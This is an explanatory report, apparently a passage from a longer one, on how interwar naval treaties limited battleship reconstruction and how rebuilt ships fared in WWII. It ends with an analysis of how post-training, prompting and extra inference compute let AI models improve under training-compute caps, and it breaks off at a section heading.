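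Japan left the number and caliber of its ships' main guns unchanged, which rivals could check fairly well, but exceeded the weight limit, which was harder to check. This fits an argument in Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) that the treaties were valuable even where governments cheated, because they limited how governments could cheat. For example, a cruiser that secretly weighed 12,000 tons instead of 10,000 was still better to face than a 20,000-ton ship with 10-inch guns. But Japan might have kept its old guns without any treaty, since new turrets were expensive.

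### What the Americans knew about the Japanese ships

The US Navy's main source on Japan was its attachés, the officers posted to the embassy in Tokyo. Around the time of the Washington conference, they relied heavily on newspapers and the Japanese navy's professional journals, according to CIMSEC, a website on maritime security. Nine naval attachés served in Japan between the wars. *Blinded by the Rising Sun* (Pyke, 2016), a thesis on American intelligence about Japan, notes that they lacked the training to identify subtle changes in naval technology.

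In the 1920s an attaché could often learn about the Japanese navy by asking. Pyke describes an exchange in early 1925 in which the American attaché found a written answer about Japanese naval aviation too vague and requested a meeting. The Japanese officer cleared up the confusion and said he would be interested in exchanging photographs of every ship and aircraft in service. *Haruna* was then in the dockyard for its first reconstruction, but Pyke's examples of this openness concern aircraft, so they do not show that the Japanese would have been as frank about a battleship's armor. The openness faded in the early 1930s, while Japan was carrying out its heaviest rebuilding, and from 1937 the secrecy was extreme. Pyke rates American assessments of the Japanese navy throughout these years as "consistently mediocre".

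The Americans also read Japanese naval messages. Safford (1952), in *A Brief History of Communications Intelligence in the United States*, says that American agents picked the lock of a safe at the Japanese consulate in New York in about 1922 and photographed a naval codebook. The Japanese used that code until December 1930, and the Americans then broke its replacement. Safford, a naval captain who worked in this field, thought the most dramatic message decoded from the second code was one from 1936, which reported that the rebuilt *Nagato* had exceeded 26 knots in trials.

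The US Navy had believed that *Nagato* could make only 23.5 knots, and it was designing its own new battleships for 24. It raised the design speed of *North Carolina* and a new *Washington* to 27 knots, and that of later ships to 28. But *Nagato* could make 26.5 knots when it was new, and the rebuilding had not made it faster. The Americans had been wrong about its speed for some fifteen years and found out only because the Japanese navy ran new trials.

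They missed the much larger change in the *Kongo* class. The table compares the rebuilt ships with two entries in an American recognition manual, the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Kongo Class BB 1-4* (1942) and *Nagato Class* (1942). The length and speed of the rebuilt *Kongo* class come from TracesOfWar's *Japanese Kongo class 1912 battleships*.

| | *Kongo* class, American entry | *Kongo* class, rebuilt | *Nagato* class, American entry | *Nagato* class, rebuilt |
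|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (feet) | 704 | 729 | 700 | 738 |
| Standard displacement (tons) | 29,300 | 31,720 to 32,350 | 32,720 | About 39,100 |
| Engine power (horsepower) | 78,000 | 136,000 | 80,000 | 82,000 |
| Top speed (knots) | 26 | 30.5 | 26 | 25 |
| Gun elevation (degrees) | 30 | 43 | 35 | 43 |

In late 1942, eight years after *Haruna* left the dockyard for the second time, the manual still understated the speed of her class by 4.5 knots and the displacement of *Nagato* by more than 6,000 tons.

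The manual did better on what an observer could see. The Division of Naval Intelligence recorded that Japan had modernized *Fuso* in 1932 and 1933 and changed its profile. Its *Japanese Battleships* (June 1943) described the shape of each class's mast and used the position of the catapults to tell *Fuso* from *Yamashiro*, but repeated the old tonnages.

The Division of Naval Intelligence apparently guessed at deck armor, since its entries for the *Kongo*, *Fuso* and *Nagato* classes all give 7 inches over the vital parts, even though the ships were very different. The guess was reasonable, as the rebuilt *Kongo* class had about 6 inches there and *Nagato* nearly 8. But the entry for *Fuso* paired the 7-inch deck with the ship's weight from before its reconstruction. If even a small part of that thickness was added in the reconstruction, the weight was probably out of date.

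The manual was meant to help sailors and pilots recognize ships, and its editors may not have had access to the most secret intelligence, so somebody in Washington may have had better figures. Still, there is little sign that the US Navy knew during the treaty years that the Japanese ships were over the limit.

It is harder to judge how much the British and Americans knew about the Italian refits. British codebreakers were reading Italian diplomatic messages around 1930, but diplomats had little reason to discuss deck thickness. American codebreakers concentrated on Japan. According to Safford, in early December 1941 the US Navy assigned 3 percent of its decryption effort and none of its translators to the German and Italian navies combined.

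### Whether anyone protested

Britain complained to Japan in 1924 about gun elevation, but neither Safford's history nor Naval Gazing's survey of interwar diplomacy mentions a British or American protest about the weight of the rebuilt Japanese or Italian ships. Both are general published accounts that may have left out a less prominent protest, and a confidential one could still be in the State Department, Foreign Office or Admiralty files for 1933 to 1936.

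Other governments probably stayed silent mainly because they did not know about the 6,000 tons. Even good intelligence could be awkward to use. If the Americans had cited the decoded report on *Nagato*, the Japanese would have learned that their code was unsafe and changed it. The report would not have proved a breach either, because the clause set no limit on speed.

Both governments also had reasons to avoid questions about their own ships. The Americans had relied on a weak reading of the same clause for *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and the British were increasing the elevation of *Warspite*'s guns after objecting to the same work on American ships. By December 1934, Japan had given notice that it would end the treaty, so a complaint about old ships could have achieved little before the limits lapsed.

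### What a government could do about a breach

An ordinary diplomatic complaint was the easiest remedy, and it could correct mistakes, as when Britain got Hughes to withdraw his false claim about British guns. It was less useful when the two sides agreed on the facts but interpreted the clause differently, as they did over gun elevation.

A government could also ask for a conference under Article XXI, but the conference could act only by mutual agreement, so the accused power had a veto. The conference had no authority to decide whether anyone had broken the treaty.

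A power could match a rival's improvements without the rival's consent or proof of a breach. The Americans could have done much of this legally, because they had used almost none of the combined 15,000-ton allowance for their five newest battleships. But if a rival had gone well over the limit, matching it ton for ton would also have broken the treaty. The Americans responded to the news about *Nagato* by designing faster new ships, which avoided this problem.

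A power that wanted to leave the treaty had to give two years' notice, and no notice could take effect before the end of 1936. An injured government might have argued that, under general international law, a serious breach released it from its own obligations, but it would have needed convincing evidence of the breach. It would also have lost the treaty's limits on new ships, which mattered far more than the rules on rebuilding old ones.

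### The 1930 rule on landing decks

The London treaty of 1930 added one explicit limit on existing battleships. Under Article 3, no capital ship in existence on 1 April 1930 could have a "landing-on platform or deck," according to the text published by NavWeaps.

The reason for the ban lies in the paragraph before it, which provided that a battleship or cruiser with a flight deck would not count as an aircraft carrier unless it was designed or adapted exclusively as one. On its own, that provision would have let a navy put a landing deck on an old battleship without using any of its carrier tonnage. The ban prevented this for existing ships, but navies could still fit platforms from which aircraft could only take off.

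This rule was easy to enforce because a flat deck long enough to land on is hard to hide. It also slightly supports the loose reading of the 1922 clause. On the strict reading, a landing deck on an old battleship was already illegal unless its owner could present it as a defense against aircraft or submarines. The delegates evidently did not think that restriction was enough, though they may just have wanted to be certain.

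The 1930 treaty also changed how navies stated the weight of their old ships. Article 6 applied the rules for standard displacement to all surface warships, so the retained ships now had a standard displacement as well as their old national rating. The delegates did not say which figure navies should use as the starting point for the 3,000-ton allowance, so a navy could still mix the two measures.

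The 1930 London Naval Treaty did not require reports on refits either. Article 10 made each power report the size and largest gun calibre of its new cruisers, destroyers and submarines within a month of starting and finishing them, but it left capital ships under the Washington rules.

### What the 1936 treaty dropped

The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in London on 25 March 1936. Japan had left the conference after the others refused to change the tonnage ratio, and Italy did not sign. The new rules therefore did not at first bind the two countries whose refits had gone furthest over the limit. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, concludes from the breakdown of the treaty system that it was vulnerable because it was neither geographically nor technically comprehensive.

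*Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* dropped almost everything in the reconstruction clause: the requirement that rebuilding serve defense against aircraft and submarines, the 3,000-ton allowance, and the bans on altering side armor or the number and mounting of the main guns. It also dropped the 1930 ban on landing decks.

Article 3 kept a narrow version of the rule on gun caliber. If a ship already carried guns larger than the new treaty allowed, its owner could not fit still larger ones when rebuilding it. The rule's effect depended on the gun limit for capital ships, which would be 14 inches if all five Washington powers accepted that limit by April 1937 and 16 inches otherwise.

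With a 14-inch limit, Article 3 would have stopped Britain from replacing *Warspite*'s 15-inch guns with 16-inch ones. But Japan did not accept that limit, so it became 16 inches. No battleship in the three navies carried larger guns, so Article 3 no longer restricted any of them. Britain could have given *Warspite* 16-inch guns, and the United States could have given them to *Arkansas*, which had 12-inch guns. Article 3 still applied to a few other vessels, including *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, whose 8-inch guns exceeded the new 6.1-inch limit for carriers.

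The new treaty still had a weight limit in Article 4, which said that no capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons and did not restrict this to new ships. If this limit covered refits, *Texas* could have gained about 8,000 tons and *Warspite* about 4,400.

### What the 1936 treaty made navies report

For the first time, the powers had to report refits. Every January, each had to tell the others about any important alterations it had made to completed ships during the previous year, if they affected characteristics on a set list. These included displacement, length, beam, draft, horsepower, speed, the type of machinery and fuel, and the number and caliber of the guns.

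| Change to an existing battleship | Limit before 1937 | Limit under the 1936 treaty | Reported under the 1936 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger main guns | Banned, except for France and Italy | Up to 16 inches | Yes |
| More main guns | Banned | None | Yes |
| Thicker side armor | Banned, with exceptions | Total weight only | Only as added weight or draft |
| Deck armor and bulges | 3,000 tons | Total weight only | Only as added weight or size |
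| New engines | Disputed | None | Yes |
| Higher gun elevation | Disputed | None | No |
| Landing deck | Banned from 1930 | None | Only through the number of aircraft |

The new rules therefore required the reports that the earlier weight limit had lacked, but they limited very little. An honest report on *Nagato*'s reconstruction under these rules would have disclosed the ship's weight, length and power, most of which American intelligence got wrong, but not the new elevation of its guns.

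The reports had other weaknesses. The treaty did not define an "important" alteration, and nobody had the right to check a report by inspecting the ship. A navy could also finish a refit in January and not report it until the following January, even though it had to announce a new battleship at least four months before laying its keel. If one of a power's shipyards rebuilt a ship for a country outside the treaty, that power had to tell the others promptly when the contract was signed.

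The negotiators also wrote a clearer procedure for responding to a rival. If a country outside the treaty authorized, built or acquired a ship above the limits, a member could notify and consult the others, and after three months each could depart from the limits. The three powers used this procedure in 1938, after Japan refused to say whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, and raised the limit to 45,000. But the procedure did not mention reconstruction, and it did not apply to a breach by a member, for which the treaty still provided no specific remedy.

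The reporting rule hardly had time to work. The treaty entered into force only in July 1937, and Britain finished rebuilding *Renown* in September 1939 and *Valiant* that November. Reports on the completed work would have been due in January 1940, but Article 24 let a country at war suspend its obligations.

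## How the rebuilt ships performed in the Second World War

Battles are an imperfect test of rebuilding, because aircraft, radar, crews and luck also affected the results. The most useful cases are those where a rebuilt ship fought alongside an unrebuilt or new one, because much else was the same for both.

### Calabria

On 9 July 1940 the British and Italian fleets met off Calabria, in southern Italy, while each was covering convoys. Admiral Andrew Cunningham had one fully rebuilt battleship, *Warspite*, and two that still had their original engines and gun elevation. The Italians had the rebuilt *Giulio Cesare* and *Conte di Cavour*. Except for the range of the Italian guns, the figures below come from the British Admiralty's staff history, *Selected Operations (Mediterranean), 1940* (1957).

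| Ship | Greatest gun range | Speed | Firing at enemy battleships |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Warspite* | 32,200 yards | 23 knots | 17 salvoes, one hit |
| *Malaya* | 23,400 yards | 23 knots | Seven salvoes, all short |
| *Royal Sovereign* | 23,400 yards | 20 knots | Never got within range |
| *Giulio Cesare* | 31,300 yards | 26 knots | No hits |

At 4 p.m. a shell fired by *Warspite* from 26,200 yards hit *Giulio Cesare* at the base of its forward funnel. It was one of the longest-range hits any ship has scored on another. The shell killed or wounded 98 men and put four of the ship's eight boilers out of action, which cut the ship's speed to 18 knots. The Italian admiral, Inigo Campioni, had counted on speed to offset the stronger British gunfire, so he broke off the battle.

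*Warspite* could not have made this hit before the dockyard increased the elevation of its guns, which until then reached only 23,700 yards. According to NavWeaps, the higher elevation extended their range to 29,000 yards, and more streamlined shells added about 3,000 more.

*Malaya* belonged to the same class and carried the same type of gun. Cunningham (1948), in *Report of an Action with the Italian Fleet off Calabria*, wrote that *Malaya*'s salvoes fell some 3,000 yards short, about what one would expect from guns with a maximum range of 23,400 yards.

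One hit is little evidence of accuracy, though, and Cunningham thought it might be called lucky. He concluded that the battle showed how hard it was to hit at long range, and that a fleet had to close in to get decisive results. But his other two battleships made closing in difficult, because he had to turn *Warspite* in a full circle to let *Malaya* catch up, and *Royal Sovereign* was too slow to join the fight.

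The Italians also gained from their rebuilding. Their guns could originally reach only about 26,000 yards, so they could barely have returned fire at this distance. Most of their salvoes fell within 1,000 yards of *Warspite*, but nearly all had a wide spread, which fits the poor reputation of the bored-out guns. Their new engines helped them escape. Cunningham estimated that they were at least five knots faster and saw little hope of catching them. *Warspite* could have kept up with them at their original speed of about 22 knots, although the Italian destroyers' smoke would still have hidden them.

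The battle did not test the thicker decks. The shell that hit *Giulio Cesare* burst in the upper part of the ship, above the main armor. By the Admiralty's count, Italian aircraft aimed more than 200 bombs at *Warspite* and the ships with it over the next three days, and none hit *Warspite*. Most Italian bombers flew at 10,000 feet or higher. The General Board had argued in 1925 that bombers would seldom hit a battleship from such heights, and this was still broadly true in 1940 for a ship under way.

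### Taranto

On the night of 11 November 1940, twenty British Swordfish biplanes from the carrier *Illustrious* attacked six Italian battleships at anchor in Taranto harbor. They dropped eleven torpedoes, and five hit, damaging two rebuilt dreadnoughts and the new *Littorio*.

| Ship | Torpedo hits | Largest hole | Repairs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Littorio*, new | 3 | 49 by 32 feet | End of March 1941 |
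| *Caio Duilio*, rebuilt | 1 | 36 by 23 feet | Mid-May 1941 |
| *Conte di Cavour*, rebuilt | 1 | 40 by 27 feet | Not in time to fight again |

Pugliese's hollow cylinders did not save *Conte di Cavour*. The torpedo struck under the forward turret and flooded two fuel tanks, and the crew had trouble keeping water out of the adjoining compartments. They abandoned the ship before dawn. By 8 a.m. its stern was on the bottom, and almost all of its deck was underwater. In deep water it would probably have been lost for good.

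*Littorio* had the same type of protection in a hull designed for it. The new ship was hit by three times as many torpedoes as each of the old ships and returned to service before either of them.

The torpedoes hit places with different levels of protection. *Conte di Cavour* was hit well forward, where the hull narrows and leaves less room for protection. *Caio Duilio* was hit 29½ feet down, near the bottom of the hull, and both of its forward magazines flooded. One of *Littorio*'s three hits was near the stern and made a much smaller hole than the others. Repair times also depend on which ships a navy wants back first. Still, *Littorio*, the new ship, did much better than the two older ones, and this is the best wartime comparison of old and new underwater protection because all three faced the same weapon in the same harbor on the same night.

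### Oklahoma and Barham

The US Navy added bulges to *Oklahoma* in the late 1920s to protect it against torpedoes. At Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the ship lay outboard of *Maryland*, exposed to the Japanese torpedo planes. In Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Oklahoma, Reports of Pearl Harbor Attack* (1941), the ship's officers estimated that five to seven torpedoes hit. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Oklahoma and USS Maryland*, up to nine hit and opened more than 250 feet of the port side.

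According to the captain's damage report, the first three torpedoes hit *Oklahoma* within about 20 seconds, apparently below the armor belt, and the ship leaned to 45 degrees. The next two followed within 50 seconds and may have struck above the belt, because the side had already rolled so far down. The crew had no time to flood compartments on the other side. The ship capsized within about ten minutes, and more than 400 men died. The executive officer escaped by walking up the side, over the ledge of the bulge and onto the ship's bottom.

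This does not show that the bulges were useless, because *Oklahoma* took at least five torpedoes, all on one side. Schumacher had thought that even a modern capital ship could survive only two, and the 1924 test of the unfinished *Washington* used only two charges against the hull.

Its sister ship *Nevada*, which had similar bulges, took one torpedo and several bombs. It got under way, and the crew beached it. According to the Bureau of Ships, nearly every compartment below the main deck flooded, and salvage crews needed two months to refloat it.

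The newer *West Virginia* had never been rebuilt, but its original hull had deeper protection. It also sank after several torpedo hits, but it settled upright. The hull design was only part of the reason, because the crew had also flooded compartments on the side opposite the hits.

On 25 November 1941 the German submarine *U-331* hit Britain's *Barham*, which had bulges but no new engines, with three torpedoes close together off the Egyptian coast. Like *Oklahoma*, the ship rolled over, and within about five minutes it blew up, killing more than 800 men. Three other old British battleships with bulges, *Malaya*, *Resolution* and *Ramillies*, each survived a single torpedo.

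These cases suggest that an old ship with bulges could usually survive one torpedo but not three or more in quick succession on the same side. They do not show how much the bulges helped, because some of the survivors might have stayed afloat without them.

New battleships could also fail badly. In December 1941, Japanese aircraft sank Britain's *Prince of Wales*, which was less than a year old. Their torpedoes carried 150 or 204 kg of explosive, according to Pacific Wrecks' *HMS Prince of Wales*, while the British had tested the ship's type of side protection against charges of up to 450 kg. But one torpedo struck near the stern and damaged a propeller shaft, in an area that neither this protection nor a bulge on an old ship could have covered.

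### Arizona

The 1929–31 rebuilding of *Arizona* added deck armor, which SNAC's *Arizona (Battleship)* describes as protection against falling shells.

The bomb that destroyed *Arizona* was a modified 16-inch naval shell. It weighed 1,760 pounds and could pierce 5.9 inches of armor, according to The World War II Multimedia Database's *USS Arizona (BB-39) Burns After Japanese Air Attack*. *Arizona*'s armored deck was thinner than that even after the rebuilding, and so was the armor over *Warspite*'s magazines. *Arizona*'s forward magazines exploded, and 1,177 of the 1,512 men aboard died.

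Two Naval History and Heritage Command accounts disagree about whether the Arizona's armored deck failed. *USS Arizona (BB-39)* says that the bomb went through the deck and exploded in a black powder magazine, which set off the other magazines. *USS Arizona During the Attack* says that the bomb apparently did not pierce the deck, and that many experts blame powder stored outside the magazines.

If the first account is right, ten years of progress in bombs had made the armor inadequate; if the second is, the armor worked and the ship was lost because of how the crew stored powder. The explosion destroyed so much of the evidence that the question may never be settled.

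### What speed did for the Kongo class

The four *Kongo*-class ships were the oldest capital ships in the Japanese navy and among the busiest. *Hiei* escorted the carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor, according to The Maritime Executive's *R/V Petrel Finds Wreck of First Japanese Battleship Lost in WWII*. *Kirishima* did the same, then went with the carriers to Midway, the Eastern Solomons and Santa Cruz, three of the main carrier battles of 1942. Without their new engines, these ships could have made only 25.9 knots and would have struggled to keep up with the carriers.

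Speed also helped them attack Guadalcanal. American aircraft controlled the surrounding sea by day, so a ship had to arrive, fire and get away mostly in the dark. In ten hours of darkness, a *Kongo*-class ship could cover 305 nautical miles at full speed, up from 259 before the second reconstruction. *Kongo* and *Haruna* bombarded the American airfield on the night of 13 October 1942 and escaped.

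A month later the navy sent *Hiei* and *Kirishima* to do it again. American cruisers and destroyers met them at very short range in the early hours of 13 November. Shell hits wrecked *Hiei*'s steering, so its engines could not carry it to safety, and aircraft then attacked it until it sank. The armor that Japan had removed in 1930 and later put back was too thin to stop even a cruiser's heavy shells at such short range.

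### Kirishima against Washington

*Kirishima* returned on the night of 14 November and met two new American battleships, *South Dakota* and *Washington*. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Admiral William Halsey, the American commander in the area, knew that the narrow waters were a bad place for battleships, but these two were all he had left.

*Washington* tracked a large ship by radar but held its fire because the target might have been *South Dakota*. *Kirishima* then turned a searchlight on *South Dakota*, which showed that the target was not *South Dakota*. The National WWII Museum's *The Second Naval Battle of Guadalcanal* gives the range as 8,400 yards, point-blank for 16-inch guns.

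In an article on NavWeaps, Robert Lundgren uses ships' reports, officers' memoirs, a sketch by *Kirishima*'s damage control officer and film of the wreck to reconstruct what followed. *Washington* fired 75 large shells in about seven minutes. The Americans counted eight hits, but the sketch shows 20, more than a quarter of those fired. Several of these had struck the water first, so the Americans would have taken them for misses.

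The shells came in at only about 7 degrees below the horizontal. One of the most damaging passed through the lower edge of the belt and exploded underneath the deck armor Japan had added, so the new plates did nothing to stop it. Lundgren also finds that the rebuilding left the side armor largely unchanged, which counts against the claim that Japan had illegally thickened the belt.

Water spread across *Kirishima*'s wide, open compartments near the waterline. The crew tried to correct the lean by flooding the other side, but in Lundgren's view this only made the ship sit lower and let in more water. It capsized almost two and a half hours after the first shots. Most of its machinery was undamaged, but with the rudders jammed the ship could not use its speed.

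*South Dakota* took at least 26 hits that night and had to withdraw. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's copy of the damage report, the damage was superficial and did not measurably impair the ship's strength, buoyancy or stability. But only one of the hits was from a 14-inch shell, so *South Dakota* faced far less severe fire than *Kirishima* did. The new ship also had electrical trouble, which began before the first hit with the shock of firing its own rear turret.

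Radar and the chance to fire first probably mattered as much in this fight as the age of the hull, so the fight does not prove that a rebuilt ship could not face a new one. *Kirishima* was certainly the weaker ship, but at 8,400 yards *Washington*'s belt probably could not have kept out armor-piercing 14-inch shells. The American design studies of the 1930s put the near limit of the immune zone at more than 20,000 yards. *Kirishima* never exploited this weakness because it was firing at the other American ship. It also carried more high-explosive shells than armor-piercing ones, because its mission was to bombard the airfield.

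### Surigao Strait

*Fuso* and *Yamashiro* were newer than the *Kongo* class, and each carried twelve 14-inch guns instead of eight, but they could reach only about 25 knots. They spent much of the war training crews or held in reserve. In October 1944 the navy sent them through Surigao Strait in the Philippines, at night, toward a waiting American fleet. Destroyers torpedoed both ships, and *Fuso* sank before the American battleships opened fire. *Yamashiro* sank after more torpedo hits and heavy shelling.

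Another five knots would hardly have saved the ships, since they were sailing into an ambush. Their lack of speed had done more harm earlier, by limiting how the navy could use them.

The six American battleships, all old, offer a better comparison. The Navy had extensively rebuilt *West Virginia*, *Tennessee* and *California* after Pearl Harbor, when no treaty applied, and they had new radar for aiming their guns. These three did most of the firing, starting at about 22,800 yards. *Pennsylvania* and *Mississippi*, rebuilt under the treaty, had older radar. *Mississippi* fired one salvo and *Pennsylvania* none. In the dark, better fire control mattered more than higher gun elevation and thicker decks, and the treaty's reconstruction clause did not mention fire control.

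### Whether the old ships caught up

Rebuilding brought some old ships up to the standard of new ones in particular respects. *Kirishima* was faster than *Washington*, and *Warspite* could fight at any range where it had a realistic chance of a hit. But the rebuilt ships were still not as well protected as new ones. The result at Taranto is strong evidence of this for torpedo protection, and the treaty's rebuilding clause kept most navies from improving the side armor that failed at Guadalcanal.

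The disputed changes have a better record in battle than the permitted ones. *Warspite* could not have hit *Giulio Cesare* without the extra gun elevation, and the *Kongo* class would have been much less useful to the carriers without new engines. Battles in which the permitted deck armor or bulges clearly affected the outcome are harder to find.

Part of this contrast comes from which evidence survives. A long-range hit is easy to credit to the guns, but nobody can tell how a damaged ship would have fared without its bulges. Ships that exploded or capsized also get more attention than those that went home for repairs. The disputed changes probably still did more to make the old ships useful, but the gap is likely smaller than these battles suggest.

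The delegates of 1922 had correctly seen torpedoes and bombs as threats, and the clause had allowed protection against both. These weapons sank *Conte di Cavour*, *Oklahoma*, *Arizona* and *Barham*. Designers had chosen most of the ships' added protection by the early 1930s, but the weapons kept improving. Regardless of the treaty, there was also a physical limit to how much a navy could add to a hull built before 1920.

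## How far a trained AI model can be improved without training a new one

A legal cap on training computation (a training cap) would hold back AI less if companies could greatly improve the models they already had.

The leading AI systems are language models, which contain billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model. Any later training of the same model is called post-training.

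Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs on decimal numbers. A common approximation, which appears in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token and running the model takes two. Pre-training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

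### Five ways to improve a model

Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as solved mathematics problems. It changes the parameters in the same way as pre-training and takes the same amount of computation per token, but it uses far fewer tokens.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The developer uses compute to generate the attempts, grade them and update the model. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) recommends reporting the compute for each step separately, because two runs with the same total can divide it very differently.

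The other methods can leave the parameters unchanged. A user can write a better prompt, for example by including solved examples or asking the model to reason step by step. A programmer can connect the model to a search engine or a calculator, or write software that has the model test its work and try again. The model can also use more computation on each question, by reasoning at greater length or by producing many answers from which a program picks one.

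The table shows what each method might cost for the model with 100 billion parameters. The token counts are only illustrations.

| Method | FLOP | Counted by a cap on pre-training only? | Counted by a cap on all training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens | 6 × 10²¹ | No | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning with 500 billion generated tokens | 4 × 10²³, plus grading | No | Yes |
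| Prompt with 1,000 extra tokens | 2 × 10¹⁴ per answer | No | No |
| Software that calls the model 80 times, for 1,000 tokens each | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ per answer | No | No |
| Reasoning for 20,000 tokens | 4 × 10¹⁵ per answer | No | No |

The choice between the two kinds of cap matters a lot. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, estimates of training computation usually cover only the final pre-training run, though some laws count more. Even the broader cap would miss the last three methods. These methods use very little computation per answer, but a popular model answers so many questions that the total can exceed the computation used to train it. In this example, that would take 1.5 billion of the long answers.

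### Compute-equivalent gain

A better score on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a better score on a reading test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase pre-training to get the same improvement. They defined it in four steps:

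1. Measure the performance of a model trained with computation *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure its performance with the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C*′, the training computation that an unenhanced model would need to perform equally well.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" uses published results, rather than new experiments, to find cases where a small enhanced model beat a large plain one. Toolformer, for example, was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold.

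| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on some tests, none in translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Step-by-step reasoning prompt | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Agent software that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times |
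| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues studied had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. But the estimates of the gains are rough and probably too high. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does best. Some of the large models used for comparison were also trained on too little text for their size, which made them easier to beat. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation for step-by-step prompting with newer models, they found smaller gains.

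A huge gain can also mean that extra pre-training hardly helps on that test. One of their estimates was 1.2 million, and they thought some estimates made by this method were implausibly high. The gains also don't simply multiply. Two enhancements worth a factor of 10 each are probably worth less than a factor of 100 together, because they may fix some of the same mistakes.

The gain from a technique can also change with the size of the model, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines that gain as a function of training computation instead of a single number. A regulator who wanted to convert improvements into FLOP would need a different rate for each task and model size.

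### What reasoning training added

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first of what the industry calls reasoning models. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates how much reasoning training improved OpenAI's o1. The group first fitted a curve relating pre-training computation to the test scores of OpenAI's ordinary models. From the curve, it estimated that GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed about 9 times as much pre-training computation to match o1 on a test of PhD-level science questions. The reasoning training itself had probably added less than 20 percent to the computation.

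A comparison of two Claude models from Anthropic gave a gain of a factor of around 10, with a range from 1 to 100. About half of the gain came from the training and half from longer thinking, or a factor of roughly 3 from each, since gains multiply. A cap on all training would have counted the computation behind only about half of the improvement. These estimates rest on few models and on guesses about which model was built from which, so they are useful only as orders of magnitude.

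GPT-5 is further evidence that post-training can substitute for size. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks, including programming.

### The growing share of post-training

According to Epoch AI, most developers used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training until late 2024. The computation used for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, has since grown quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, used 3.75 percent as much computation as pre-training, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning computation more than tenfold between o1 and its successor, o3.

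*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports a direct measurement for a whole family of models: reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million hours of chip time, 17 percent of the total, leaving out the generation of some training data. Its share of the FLOP was probably smaller, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, 17 percent of the chip time would be about 9 percent of the FLOP.

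The highest figure comes from Cursor, a company that makes programming software. It built its model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a base model that the Chinese company Moonshot had released openly. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85 percent of the model's computation went into additional training and reinforcement learning, more than five times as much as went into the base. A cap that counted only the original training would have missed most of that computation.

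### Gains from one base model

Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 also allow one of the cleanest comparisons between releases, because Cursor states that it built both from the same version of Kimi K2.5. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificially generated tasks. The table shows the percentage of programming tasks each model solved, along with results for two models from larger companies.

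| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 82.7 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 73.7 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| CursorBench 3.1 | 52.2 | 63.2 | 64.8 | 64.3 |

The later model failed about a fifth fewer tasks on Terminal-Bench. By May 2026, further training had brought an open base model close to Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on all three tests, although all three measure programming and one is Cursor's own benchmark.

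Cursor's next step was to train a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total computation. This suggests that it saw more to gain from a new base model than from another round on the old one. But Cursor had been short of computing power until it formed a partnership with SpaceX, so it may not have had enough to train a new base model earlier.

The record at OpenAI is less clear because the company keeps secret which base model each of its models was built on. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base, and that post-training alone therefore drove 18 months of progress. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* instead guesses, from prices and knowledge cutoff dates, that the released version of o3 was built on the newer GPT-4.1. If so, some of the gain credited to post-training came from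 a better base.

### More computation for each answer

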